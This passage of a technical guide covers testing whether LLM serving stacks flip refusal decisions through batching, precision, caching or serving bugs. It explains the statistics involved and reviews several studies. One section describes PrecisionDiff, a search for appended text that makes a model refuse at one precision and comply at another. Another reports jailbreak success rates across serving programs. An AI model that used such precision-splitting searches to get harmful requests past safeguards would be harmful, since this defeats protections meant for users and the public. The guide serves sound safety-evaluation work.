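| 1% | 26% | 63% | about 300 |
| 2.39% | 52% | 91% | about 124 |

The last row shows the highest rate among the 15 models in Kadadekar's larger test, which used automatic scoring. The lowest rate was zero. CAISI's hacking test had 30 requests, so at a rate of 0.16% it would have only a 5% chance of containing a flip. Finding no flips is also weak evidence that they are rare, because with none in 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate still extends to 3.6%.

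The formula assumes that prompts flip independently, so sending the same 100 prompts 19 times is no substitute for sending 1,900 different ones. With repeated prompts, the same few near-ties will probably account for most of the flips. Rewording one request many times has a similar drawback.

One flip doesn't show that a stack has a fault either, because control runs produce flips too. Suppose the noise floor is 0.16% and a bug doubles the rate to 0.32%. In 1,870 prompts, a tester should expect about three flips without the bug and six with it. But a correct stack would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so the flip count alone can't reliably reveal the bug, even with a set this large.

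### Prompts near the boundary

A tester can expose more differences per prompt by choosing prompts with small margins. *Same Request, Different Answer* shows how much the margin matters by comparing the tokens that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B chose in llama.cpp with and without cache reuse, up to the point where the two runs diverged.

| Margin without reuse (logits) | Tokens | Tokens that changed | Share |
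|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

The 4% of tokens with a margin below 1 accounted for 61 of the 65 changes. These changes occurred while the model was working as an agent with software tools, not refusing requests, but a near-tie between "Sorry" and "First" should be just as sensitive.

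Such prompts are easy to find if the stack returns logits. The tester runs a large set of borderline requests, such as the lock question, on the reference stack and records the margin at the token where the reply commits to refusing or helping, which is often the first token.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) show how to find near-ties without seeing the logits. They send many very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer, which they call border inputs. In tests on nine models, 20,000 prompts yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, depending on the model. They also found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how extensively they searched.

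With five border inputs and three samples of each, Chauvin and colleagues could often detect a single extra step of training, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A border input for one provider's copy of a model was more likely than other prompts to be one for another provider's copy. There was almost no such link between different models, so a tester has to search again for each model. Because the prompts are random fragments, a tester also can't infer anything about refusals from a changed answer.

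Harmless rounding also changes near-ties, which is their main drawback as test prompts. When Kadadekar repeated the batching test on an enriched subset of prompts, the share of safety labels that changed rose from 0.51% to 1.68%, and the share for control questions rose from 0.14% to 0.42% (all figures before the check by hand). Both rates roughly tripled, so the enriched set produced more flips without making safety prompts stand out much more from the controls. Its flip rate is also a poor estimate of what users see, because users also send requests that aren't borderline.

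It makes sense to include prompts with a range of margins, not only the smallest. A prompt with a margin of 0.01 can flip after almost any change to the stack. One with a margin of 2 will rarely flip from rounding, but a fault that moves a logit by 3 could easily flip it. The tester can compare the flips with those in the control runs within each range of margins.

### Searching for prompts that split two precisions

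A tester can have a program construct borderline prompts instead of looking for them. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PrecisionDiff, a tool that compares one model run at two numerical precisions. It starts with a harmful request and searches for text to append so that the model refuses at one precision and complies at the other. At each step, it tries many variations of the text at both precisions and keeps the one that comes closest to producing this split.

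Wang and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and allowed up to 500 steps for each. The table shows the share of requests for which PrecisionDiff succeeded, meaning that the model refused in the first format of the pair and complied in the second.

| Model | BF16 and FP16 | BF16 and INT16 | INT16 and INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
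| Mistral 7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

They also compared PrecisionDiff with other methods on two of the models, this time with a limit of 200 steps. PrecisionDiff succeeded on 72.0% of requests for Vicuna and 68.0% for Llama 2. Ordinary fuzzing, which makes many random changes to an input, succeeded on 8.0% and none. A standard jailbreak search that looks at only one precision reached 50.0% on Vicuna and 8.0% on Llama 2. The 84.0% average isn't comparable with these results because it came from longer searches and more models. Searching both copies at once therefore helped more on Llama 2, where differences were harder to find.

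Wang and colleagues found prompts that only BF16 refused and prompts that only FP16 refused. When they searched for the second kind, they succeeded on 52% to 72% of requests within 200 steps. They call BF16 the higher-precision format because developers usually train in it, but FP16 rounds more finely, with 10 bits for the fraction compared with BF16's 7. The results therefore don't show that fewer bits make a model less safe.

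It is also unclear how much the effect depends on precision itself. Wang and colleagues got identical outputs when they loaded both copies at the same precision, which rules out random variation. But if the added text brings the model to a near-tie between answers, a different batch size or kernel might also change the answer. Running the finished prompts at one precision while varying the batch size and kernel would settle this.

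PrecisionDiff's labels are also crude. It labels a reply by its opening words, so "Sure, here is how" counts as compliance even if nothing useful follows, and a refusal followed by harmful instructions counts as safe. The main test uses old 7-billion-parameter models, and newer models may behave differently.

Each harmful request in the Llama 2 test also needed text that a search had tailored to it, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the 68.0% that a change of precision alone can get more than two-thirds of harmful requests past the model's safeguards. The experiment shows that a program can find such prompts, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would come across one. The result matters more for attackers, who can run their own search. An evaluator who tests only in BF16 can't assume that an attack that fails there will also fail in FP16.

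### Bugs that need several requests

Some faults never appear when a tester sends one request at a time, whatever the prompt. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called GRIEF to look for these faults. Its test input is a trace, a timed list of events such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting.

GRIEF changes a trace in three ways. It can shift the times of events so that requests overlap differently. It can add, remove or alter events, for example by cancelling a request halfway through. It can join parts of two traces, such as one that fills the cache and another that puts the server under heavy load. It then runs the new trace and uses signals such as response time and cache activity to decide which traces to change further.

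The next problem is to recognise a fault. GRIEF uses three kinds of oracle:

| Oracle | What GRIEF checks | Example of a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What a client can see from outside | A request times out or returns garbled text |
| Relational | Whether the same prompt gets the same answer in different conditions | An answer changes when other requests overlap with it |
| Structural | The server's record of its cache | The server reuses cached data that belongs to a different version of the model |

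Before reporting a suspicious result as a bug, GRIEF replays the trace under controlled conditions with greedy decoding and finds the first token that differs from the original run. If the original token is among the replay's most likely candidates and close to the top one, GRIEF attributes the difference to rounding. Otherwise, it treats the difference as a fault.

Suppose a reply began with "First" in the original run and "Sorry" in the replay. If the replay gave "Sorry" a probability of 51% and "First" 49%, the log-probability gap would be 0.04 nats, and GRIEF would normally drop the case. At 97% and 0.1%, the gap would be 6.9 nats, far more than rounding usually produces.

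This is a good way to avoid false alarms, and it works for comparisons between stacks too. But a safety tester shouldn't discard the near-ties, since a user who gets "First" may still receive harmful instructions. A real fault that moves the logits only slightly would also be dismissed as rounding error.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, with a Qwen model of only 0.5 billion parameters. They report 15 suspected vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed 10 of them, and two have entries in CVE, a public list of security flaws. The paper's breakdown by type covers only 13:

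| Type of fault | Suspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts the state that another uses | 7 | 7 |
| One request severely slows others | 4 | 2 |
| The server crashes or stops responding | 2 | 1 |

Faults that corrupt state are the most worrying for a safety test because nothing looks wrong. To study one such fault, Zhao and colleagues ran mathematics problems on Qwen3 8B alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered it. The answers stayed stable with the harmless request, which ruled out ordinary batching effects. With the triggering request, one problem's answer changed from the correct 87 to 63 in all ten trials. The reply was still fluent, but the model had left one of the three numbers out of its final sum.

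Replacing the triggering request's text with a repeated string or a long run of digits did not change the wrong answers at all, so the trigger seems to depend on how the requests overlap rather than on what the other user writes. Zhao and colleagues didn't test refusals, but a fault that can drop a number from a sum might also make a model miss an instruction to refuse.

Other faults could distort an evaluation without changing any answer. In one vLLM test, a single client running at most one request at a time nearly stopped the server from replying to anyone else. Only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token in 47 minutes, compared with 3,618 in the period before. An evaluation program could mistake the resulting timeouts, or Ollama's rejections of tool requests, for model refusals.

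GRIEF can't show that a server is free of such bugs, because what it finds depends on the traces it starts with and how long it runs. Its structural checks also need access to the server's cache records, which customers of a hosted service won't have.

### Testing a stack against itself

GRIEF's relational check needs only one stack. Like equivalence modulo inputs in compiler testing, it changes something that shouldn't affect the result and tests whether the result stays the same. This avoids many of the problems of comparing two stacks, such as different templates and hidden default settings.

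Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran four tests of this kind on vLLM and SGLang. They sent a prompt alone and then in batches with other prompts. They processed a prompt whole and then in chunks. They generated a reply one token at a time, then gave the server the finished text to process in one pass. They ran a prompt on an empty cache, then ran it again after another request had filled the cache. The table shows how many pairs of logits matched to the last bit when each program used FlashAttention 3.

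| Program and mode | Model | Other requests (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | One token at a time or one pass (of 384) | Cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, normal | Gemma 3 4B | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
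| SGLang, deterministic | Gemma 3 4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |

Both special modes passed every test with Llama but failed every test with Gemma. The results also depend on the kernel: when SGLang's deterministic mode ran Llama with its Triton kernel, only 3 of the 384 pairs in the third test matched. A tester who plans to rely on one of these modes should therefore run all four tests with the exact model and kernel they will use.

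Matching every bit is much stricter than giving the same answer. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch shows numerical variation, not necessarily a bug. They have a stake in the result because Vosti, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, is their own serving program. For a safety test, it makes sense to check refusals as well. If a refusal flips when the cache is on, rounding is the likely cause if the margin was 0.02, but the tester should suspect the cache if the margin was 4.

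The server's history is also worth testing. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, vLLM gave the same results in all 80 agent tasks when each run with the cache on had a freshly started server. When both runs shared one server, between 7 and 22 of the 80 tasks diverged. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. Repeating a run on the same server changed the results of 31 of 80 tasks with this cache on and one with it off.

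These differences came from what earlier requests had left in the cache. In a further test with 100 mathematics problems, llama.cpp gave identical answers whenever the cache started in the same state. The tester should therefore compare a new server with one that has already handled many requests, and save the order of those requests so that others can recreate the state.

A change in the text of a reply often doesn't change the result. When a 4-bit model was tested on 500 mathematics problems, turning on cache reuse changed the text of 45.4% of replies but changed whether the answer was right on only 12 problems.

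One of these tests can easily run without changing anything, so the tester should check the server's own records to confirm that the cache, batch or server changed. llama.cpp's command to erase the cache reported success but left the cache intact. vLLM had the opposite problem, because its responses gave no count of reused tokens even when its log showed that the cache was working. Kadadekar tested whether neighbouring requests affect refusals and found no overall effect, but could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The test could also detect only effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more, so a smaller one remains possible.

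A stack can pass all of these tests and still be incorrect, because a fault that affects every run equally causes no difference between runs. For example, a server that always adds a second start-of-text token would pass, and finding the mistake would require comparing the server with another stack or inspecting the tokens.

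## Comparing answers and counting changed decisions

Once two stacks have answered the same prompts, the tester must decide what counts as a difference. A strict comparison flags almost every pair of replies, including many that differ only in the last digits of a logit or in the choice between "can't" and "cannot". A looser comparison counts only changed decisions, but a person or a program must label each reply, and the labels can be wrong.

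### Four levels of comparison

| Level | What it catches | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Any numerical change | Almost any two correct stacks, because they round differently |
| Distance between probabilities | Shifts too small to change a token | Large shifts at tokens that were never in doubt |
| First differing token | The point where two replies part | Harmless rewording |
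| Changed safety label | A refusal that becomes an answer, or the reverse | Pairs that the labeller misreads |

Comparing bits makes sense when two runs should do exactly the same arithmetic, as when vLLM runs a prompt alone and then in a batch, both times in batch-invariant mode. Two different programs normally produce different bits, so the tester learns almost nothing from a mismatch between them.

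To measure how far apart two stacks are, a tester should compare log-probabilities instead of raw logits, because adding the same number to every logit changes none of the probabilities. Pape and colleagues used the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( (1/k) Σ (a_t − b_t)² )

Here k is the number of tokens before the two replies diverge, and a_t and b_t are the log-probabilities the two stacks gave to the top token at position t. An error of 0.1 means the probabilities differ by about 10%. Most programs stayed within 0.01 of transformers. But the calculation excludes the token where the replies diverge, which is the position that matters most for a flip.

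KL divergence, which Lu and Ni used to measure their noise floor, covers every candidate token, but its size may not show whether a decision changed. Suppose that "Sorry" and "First" are the only candidates for the first word of a reply. If one stack gives them probabilities of 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the divergence is 0.0008 nats, yet the greedy reply changes from a refusal to an answer. If the probabilities are instead 99% and 1% on the first stack and 90% and 10% on the second, the divergence is 0.071 nats, almost 90 times larger, but the greedy reply is still a refusal.

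The first differing token is easy to find and doesn't require logits. Pape and colleagues divide its position k by the length of the longer reply:

S = k / max(|y_A|, |y_B|)

Two replies that first differ at token 12 of 600 score 0.02, and identical replies score 1. On the science questions in GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B's replies on Ollama differed from its replies on transformers as early as the 12th token. A difference that early is a reason to check whether the prompts or settings differ, and on Ollama both did. But the position alone doesn't show whether the meaning changed. "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" differ almost immediately but mean the same thing.

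Most changes in wording don't change the decision. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), one of the project reports behind Kadadekar's paper on batching, compares replies from three small models at five batch sizes with their replies to the same prompts sent alone. Its percentages imply that 246 of the 2,805 pairs differed in text, but only 32 differed in label. Counting changed texts would have overstated the number of changed decisions almost eightfold.

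Labels also hide some differences, such as the amount of useful detail in a reply, which CAISI scored separately.

### The labeller is a second oracle

When a label changes, either the model's decision changed or the labeller gave two equivalent replies different labels. The labeller is therefore also a test oracle, and its errors can be counted as changed decisions.

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), a summary of the project to which Kadadekar's studies belong, describes a labeller that searches each reply for about 15 patterns typical of refusals. The report's appendices define a flip as a change in this label, so two refusals in different words should not count as a flip, as long as the labeller recognises both. An early version looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed the same words with a curly one. Because of this error, a single AdvBench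 prompt produced five false flips at several batch sizes.

Small errors of this kind matter because real flips are rare. Suppose 8% of replies change their wording between two stacks, and the labeller is inconsistent on 4% of the reworded pairs. It will then report false flips on 0.32% of prompts, twice the real flip rate that Kadadekar eventually estimated. But if the labeller makes the same error on both replies, such as mislabelling each as compliance because it misses a curly apostrophe, it reports no flip.

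A language model can do the labelling instead, but it won't necessarily agree with the pattern search. *Technical Report 138 v2* measures the agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. In one test they agreed on 92.7% of replies, but kappa was only 0.234. Nearly all the replies were refusals, so chance alone would have produced about 90.5% agreement. In another test they agreed on 70.9% of replies, but kappa was zero.

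A judge model also runs on a serving stack, which has its own rounding and default settings. Kadadekar's project used a Qwen model as judge and served it with Ollama, the program that added a hidden repetition penalty in Pape and colleagues' tests. The tester should keep the judge's stack fixed while comparing the others, and have the judge grade some replies twice. If the judge labels the same text differently the second time, some of the flips come from the judge.

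The best check is for people to read every pair whose label changed, which is practical because there are usually only a few dozen. The readers should see the two replies side by side in random order, without knowing which stack produced which, and judge whether the model's decision changed. Two people should do this separately so the tester can calculate kappa for them as well.

Reading only the pairs whose labels differ removes false flips but can't find missed ones. The readers should also read a random sample of pairs whose texts differ but whose labels match. If they read 200 of these and find no missed flips, the 95% confidence interval for the missed-flip rate among such pairs still extends to about 1.8%.

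### McNemar's exact test

Both stacks answer the same prompts, so their labels come in pairs, and only the pairs that differ show which stack refuses more often. Let b be the number of prompts that stack A refuses and stack B answers, and let c be the number that go the other way. If neither stack leans towards refusal, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one the tester found:

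p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If b and c are equal, p is 1.

Suppose that stack A answers 40 of 100 harmful requests and stack B answers 49. At least two quite different sets of flips could produce this result:

| | Flips in one direction | Flips in both directions |
|---|---|---|
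| A refuses, B answers | 9 | 14 |
| A answers, B refuses | 0 | 5 |
| Net change | 9 | 9 |
| Calculation | 2 × 1 / 512 | 2 × 16,664 / 524,288 |
| p | 0.004 | 0.064 |

Nine flips against none would be unlikely if each flip were a fair coin toss, so the tester should look for something that pushes the model towards compliance, such as a missing system prompt. Fourteen against five is weaker evidence, because near-ties falling at random would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 16 tries. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 40% with 49% would get a p-value of about 0.2 in both cases and miss the difference between them.

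The test needs at least six flips to reach significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. Five flips in the same direction give p = 0.0625, and six give p = 0.031. If 0.16% of prompts flip, a tester needs about 3,750 prompts to expect six flips.

The test measures only whether the changes favor one direction, so it can miss a serious fault. If a bug turns 20 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals, p is 1 although 40 decisions have changed. The net difference also understates the number of changes in Pape and colleagues' mathematics results. Ollama and transformers gave different answers to 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, but their scores differed by only 219 problems.

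The tester can use the same formula to compare the number of changed labels with the number in a control run, in which one stack is restarted. For each prompt, the tester records whether the label changed between the two stacks and whether it changed after the restart. If the label changed only between the stacks for 12 prompts and only after the restart for 3, p is 0.035, which suggests that switching stacks changes more labels than the noise floor accounts for.

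All of this assumes the pairs are independent. In *Technical Report 138 v2*, one Llama model had one safety flip at each of five batch sizes. If the same prompt flipped each time, those five flips are one piece of evidence. The tester should count each prompt once, or choose one batch size in advance.

Running many tests also produces false positives, because one in twenty will give a p below 0.05 by chance. The same report compares safety and control flips in 20 ways and describes the smallest p, 0.033, as significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction. That correction requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.0025 (0.05/20), so 0.033 is not significant after the correction.

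### Kadadekar's four studies of batching

Kadadekar's paper is the most direct attempt to count refusals that change with batching. It combines four studies, all with greedy decoding:

| What changed | Scale | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Three models, 31,410 graded replies | 0.51% of safety labels changed, and 0.14% of control labels |
| Batch size, with more models | 15 models, 127,224 records | Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as control labels |
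| The other requests in the batch | Three models, 14,250 records | No overall effect, but 28 of 31 flips went towards unsafe answers |
| Kernels | 55 cases that had flipped before | 22 flips with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant ones |

The batch-size study ran two small Llama 3.2 models and one small Qwen2.5 model, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on a laptop GPU. It sent each prompt to vLLM alone and then in groups of 2 to 32. A further test put several prompts into a single call to ensure that they shared a batch. This test changed 0.80% of safety labels and agreed with the main test in 99.4% of cases. Agreement is high mainly because flips are rare. Two methods with these flip rates would agree on about 98.7% of cases even if they never flipped the same prompt.

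One person read 63 of the cases in which a safety label changed and found that only 17 were real changes of behaviour. The other 46 were errors by the labeller, typically on refusals that had only been reworded. Before this check, safety labels had seemed to change almost four times as often as control labels.

Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. Banterhearts Research Lab shows where this comes from:

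0.6% × 17/63 = 0.16%

The 0.6% is the original flip rate, rounded. Using the paper's own figure of 0.51% would give 0.14%, the same as the uncorrected rate for the control questions. Banterhearts Research Lab gives a range of 0.10% to 0.24%, which accounts for chance variation in the 17 out of 63 but not for mistakes by the reader or flips the labeller missed.

It is also unclear which cases the person read. Banterhearts Research Lab describes a review of 44 candidates, but the next paragraph gives the result as 17 out of 63. *Technical Report 138 v2*, dated six days earlier, lists the 44 and notes that no human had reviewed them. Another 757 cases from this study were still unreviewed. The 17 real flips are good evidence that the automatic count was much too high, but 0.16% is only a rough estimate.

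The word "safety" also covers more than refusals here. Of the 44 candidates, 12 came from jailbreak prompts, and the other 32 concerned truthfulness or social bias. *Technical Report 138 v2* counts truthfulness questions as safety tests, but the paper's appendix lists them as controls. When the study was repeated on borderline prompts, 1.68% of safety labels and 0.42% of control labels changed. Of the 27 safety labels that changed, 12 were on truthfulness, 10 on bias, 5 on jailbreaks and none on AdvBench's plain harmful requests. If the truthfulness questions count as controls, the rates become about 1.2% and 1.1%, and safety labels no longer appear much less stable than control labels.

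*Technical Report 141*, the larger study, also found no special weakness in safety decisions. In its first seven models, the flip rate was 0.63% for safety and 0.47% for controls. Across all 15 models, the rates were 0.75% and 0.80%, a ratio of 0.94. Averaging each model's figures instead gives a ratio of about 1.07, so it is safest to treat the two rates as about equal.

The direction of the flips changed too. In the three-model study, after the apostrophe correction, 26 candidates moved towards less safe answers and 18 towards safer ones, a split that would often arise by chance if both directions were equally likely (p = 0.29). Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Batching therefore doesn't consistently make models less safe. Nobody had read the 15-model flips when Banterhearts Research Lab wrote its summary, so they may include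 many labelling errors.

The type of safety training didn't predict which models flipped most, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. The share of replies whose text changed at all was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a label can't change unless the text does, but it is still useful because testers can easily compare texts before labeling them. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests that a model whose text changes in more than 15% of replies will probably have a safety-flip rate above 1%.

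The study of neighbouring requests ran each safety prompt through vLLM alone and then alongside seven others, which were harmless, jailbreaks, refusal prompts or a mixture. Kadadekar reports no overall effect but notes that, across three of these conditions, 28 of 31 flips were in the unsafe direction. *Technical Report 143*, which describes the study in detail, replaces a first version that was withdrawn because it presented a "clean null" and left out the direction of the flips.

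The null result is weak evidence against a difference, because Banterhearts Research Lab ran McNemar's test on each model separately and each condition flipped only about two to four prompts per model. Even four flips in the same direction give p = 0.125, so those tests had almost no chance of detecting a difference. When the lab combined the models, 11 of the 12 flips in the mixed condition were unsafe, which gives p = 0.006.

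The count of 28 out of 31 may overstate the evidence in the other direction. All three conditions used the same prompts and the same baseline replies, which came from sending each prompt alone. If a few borderline prompts were refused when sent alone, each could count as an unsafe flip three times. The labels are also in doubt, because the paper's appendix describes a language-model judge for this study, but *Technical Report 143* records that no such judge ran.

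In the last study, Kadadekar used an H100 to rerun 55 cases whose labels had changed in the three-model study. With vLLM's standard kernels, 25 texts and 22 labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, no text or label changed.

Kadadekar chose these cases because they had flipped before, so 22 out of 55 doesn't show how often refusals change in normal use. The comparison between kernels is still valid because both sets of kernels ran the same cases on the same machine. Banterhearts Research Lab reports p = 0.0000005 for the difference between 22 and none. Some of the cases may be the same prompt at several batch sizes, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies, but it is still strong.

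The unchanged texts are stronger evidence than the unchanged labels because they don't depend on the labeller. They show that the order of addition caused the changes on this stack, but how many refusals it changed is less certain. If the same share of automatic flips is real as in the earlier review (17 of 63), only about 6 of the 22 flips here are real. A list of fragile prompts from one machine may not apply to another, since 33 of the 55 cases didn't flip on the new chip, and only 15 of the 22 that did went in the same direction as before.

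### Jailbreaks on six serving programs

Pape and colleagues compared whole serving programs instead of batch sizes. They ran jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench on two models and measured the attack success rate, the share of prompts for which the jailbreak worked:

| Program | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| transformers | 48.9 | 2.0 |
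| llama.cpp | 48.2 | 2.0 |
| LMDeploy | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| SGLang | 47.1 | 2.0 |
| Ollama | 42.9 | 2.0 |

The DeepSeek model's rates differ by up to 8.9 points, and Pape and colleagues conclude that the choice of program is a "previously unrecognized security variable". To judge this conclusion, a reader needs to know whether they had removed the extra start-of-text token from Ollama and LMDeploy and turned off Ollama's repetition penalty, but they don't mention doing so for this test. Ollama's mathematics scores in their other robustness tests stayed close to the uncorrected 61.87%, so the defaults were probably still in place in this test too.

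Ollama has the lowest attack success rate, so its hidden settings may have made the model look safer. The model may not have refused more often, though, because a jailbreak can also fail when the reply is too short or confused to be useful, and the attack success rate doesn't distinguish such replies from refusals. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama shortened this model's answers to science questions by more than 9,000 tokens on average.

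Leaving out Ollama and LMDeploy reduces the gap to 4.7 points, the difference between vLLM and SGLang. This remaining gap deserves attention because the mathematics gap for the same model almost disappeared after similar exclusions. Variation between repeated runs doesn't explain it, since the standard deviation over twelve seeds was only 1.1 points for vLLM and 1.3 for SGLang.

It is less clear that the gap would hold for other jailbreaks. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so if Pape and colleagues used them all, 4.7 points is about five requests. Even if all five flips went the same way, McNemar's test would give p = 0.0625. The twelve seeds don't help, since they repeat the same requests. The full gap of 8.9 points is about nine requests, and p could be 0.004, 0.064 or something else, depending on how many flips cancelled out, which the published rates don't show.

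It is odd that this model's jailbreak scores varied between seeds, because its mathematics scores, measured with greedy decoding, were identical across all twelve seeds on every program. If Pape and colleagues used greedy decoding for the jailbreak tests too, the grader may have labelled the same replies differently from run to run.

Llama's identical scores suggest that few of these prompts were close to the boundary for it, though each program could have failed on a different 2% of them. A tester who tried only Llama would have found no difference in score between the programs, despite Ollama's altered prompt and penalty.

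### Sampled replies

Many services run models at a temperature above zero, so that the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. A changed label between two single replies then means very little. If a model refuses a prompt with probability q on both stacks, the chance that their labels differ is:

P(different labels) = 2q(1 − q)

If each stack refuses a prompt with probability q = 0.9, two identical stacks disagree 18% of the time. The tester therefore has to send each prompt to both stacks many times and compare how often each one refuses.

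Setting the same random seed on both stacks doesn't avoid this, because two programs can use the seed in different ways. Repeated sampling is safer, and tests of remote services work similarly by comparing whole sets of replies.

For one prompt, with r replies from each stack, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates is:

SE = √( q_A(1 − q_A)/r + q_B(1 − q_B)/r )

Suppose that stack A refuses a prompt 90% of the time and stack B refuses it 80% of the time. With 10 replies from each stack, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, too large to reveal the 10-point difference. With 100 replies from each, it falls to 5 points. A tester who uses many prompts needs fewer replies to each one. With 10 replies from each stack to each of 100 such prompts, the standard error of the average difference is about 1.6 points.

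A shuffling test checks whether that average could be due to chance. The tester randomly splits each prompt's 20 replies into two groups of 10, then recalculates the average difference over all prompts. After repeating this 10,000 times, the tester counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. If this happens 200 times, p is about 0.02. The tester shuffles replies only within each prompt, so a prompt that both stacks nearly always refuse can't distort the result.

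Near-ties affect outcomes less under sampling than under greedy decoding. Suppose that "Sorry" leads "First" by 0.05 logits on one stack and trails by 0.05 on the other, and no other token is likely. Greedy decoding always refuses on the first stack and always answers on the second. At a temperature of 1, the chance of "Sorry" falls only from 51.2% to 48.8%. A tester who finds a flip with greedy decoding should therefore repeat the prompt at the temperature the service uses. If the refusal rate barely differs between the stacks, rounding at a near-tie is a likely explanation, while a fall from 95% to 20% would point to a larger change in the probabilities.

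Sampling also adds noise to total scores. When Pape and colleagues repeated their mathematics test at a temperature of 0.7, the DeepSeek model averaged 78.1% on transformers and 76.5% on vLLM, and the standard deviation across seeds on vLLM rose from zero to 3.9 points. With twelve runs on each program, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the 1.6-point gap could easily be chance. Ollama's average of 61.7% is still much lower than chance would likely explain.

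## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When two stacks' outputs differ more than the control runs can explain, the tester has to find out which stack is wrong, and where. The usual order is to reproduce the difference, shorten the test, switch settings one at a time, compare the programs' intermediate values layer by layer, and confirm the cause with a fix. The quicker steps come first because rerunning a prompt takes minutes, while matching up the internals of two programs by hand can take days.

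### Reproducing and shortening the test

The tester first reruns the prompt on both stacks with the saved tokens and settings, one request at a time on a freshly started server. If the difference appears in one run out of 20, the tester needs about 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. At that rate, a few clean runs after a fix are almost no evidence that the fix worked. If the difference never appears when requests run alone, the tester has to save and replay the whole pattern of requests, as GRIEF does.

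A tester can shorten prompts by trial deletion, as McKeeman's script shortened C programs, but each deletion also changes the gaps between the logits of candidate tokens. Suppose the original prompt exposes a kernel that drops tokens, and a shorter version gives "Sorry" and "First" nearly equal logits. The labels still differ, so the script keeps the deletion, even though the difference now comes from rounding error instead of the kernel fault. To avoid this, the tester should keep a deletion only if the logits still differ by much more than they do in control runs.

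Some faults appear only with long prompts. If a program wrongly limits attention to the last 1,024 tokens, a 900-token prompt won't reveal the fault. A difference that disappears below a particular prompt length is therefore a useful clue to its cause.

The reply is usually easier to shorten. If two replies first differ at token 212, the tester can give both stacks the prompt and the 211 tokens they share, then compare a single forward pass. The difference may disappear in this test, because servers often use different kernels to process existing text than to generate new text. In that case, the tester can look for the cause in the decode phase.

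### Switching one setting at a time

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, read 70 resolved reports to study how developers of vLLM and SGLang track down silent errors, which are bugs that make replies worse without producing an error message. Developers had switched settings in over 60% of the reports, written a minimal test in over 60%, and compared the program with another one in about half. Some had also searched old versions for the change that introduced the bug. If each test halves the range, searching 1,000 changes takes about 10 tests.

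Several of the bugs that Gu and colleagues describe would respond to a particular switch:

| Switch | Bug it would point to |
|---|---|
| From several GPUs to one | vLLM divided the final scoring layer of a Qwen3 model wrongly between GPUs |
| CUDA graphs off | vLLM gave wrong output for the speech model Whisper |
| Another attention kernel | A FlashInfer kernel made Qwen 2's output in SGLang differ from transformers |
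| From 4-bit weights to 16-bit | Numbers overflowed in one of vLLM's 4-bit kernels |
| From BF16 to FP32 | A running total in vLLM lost precision |

Switching one setting can change more than the tester intends. The llama.cpp code change *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* fixed a bug in the program that converts model files. For Llama models, the converter has to reorder the rows of the query and key weights. It did this for 16-bit BF16 files but not for the 4-bit NVFP4 format, so the 4-bit models produced gibberish. A tester comparing the two formats would naturally but wrongly blame the gibberish on the coarser rounding at 4 bits.

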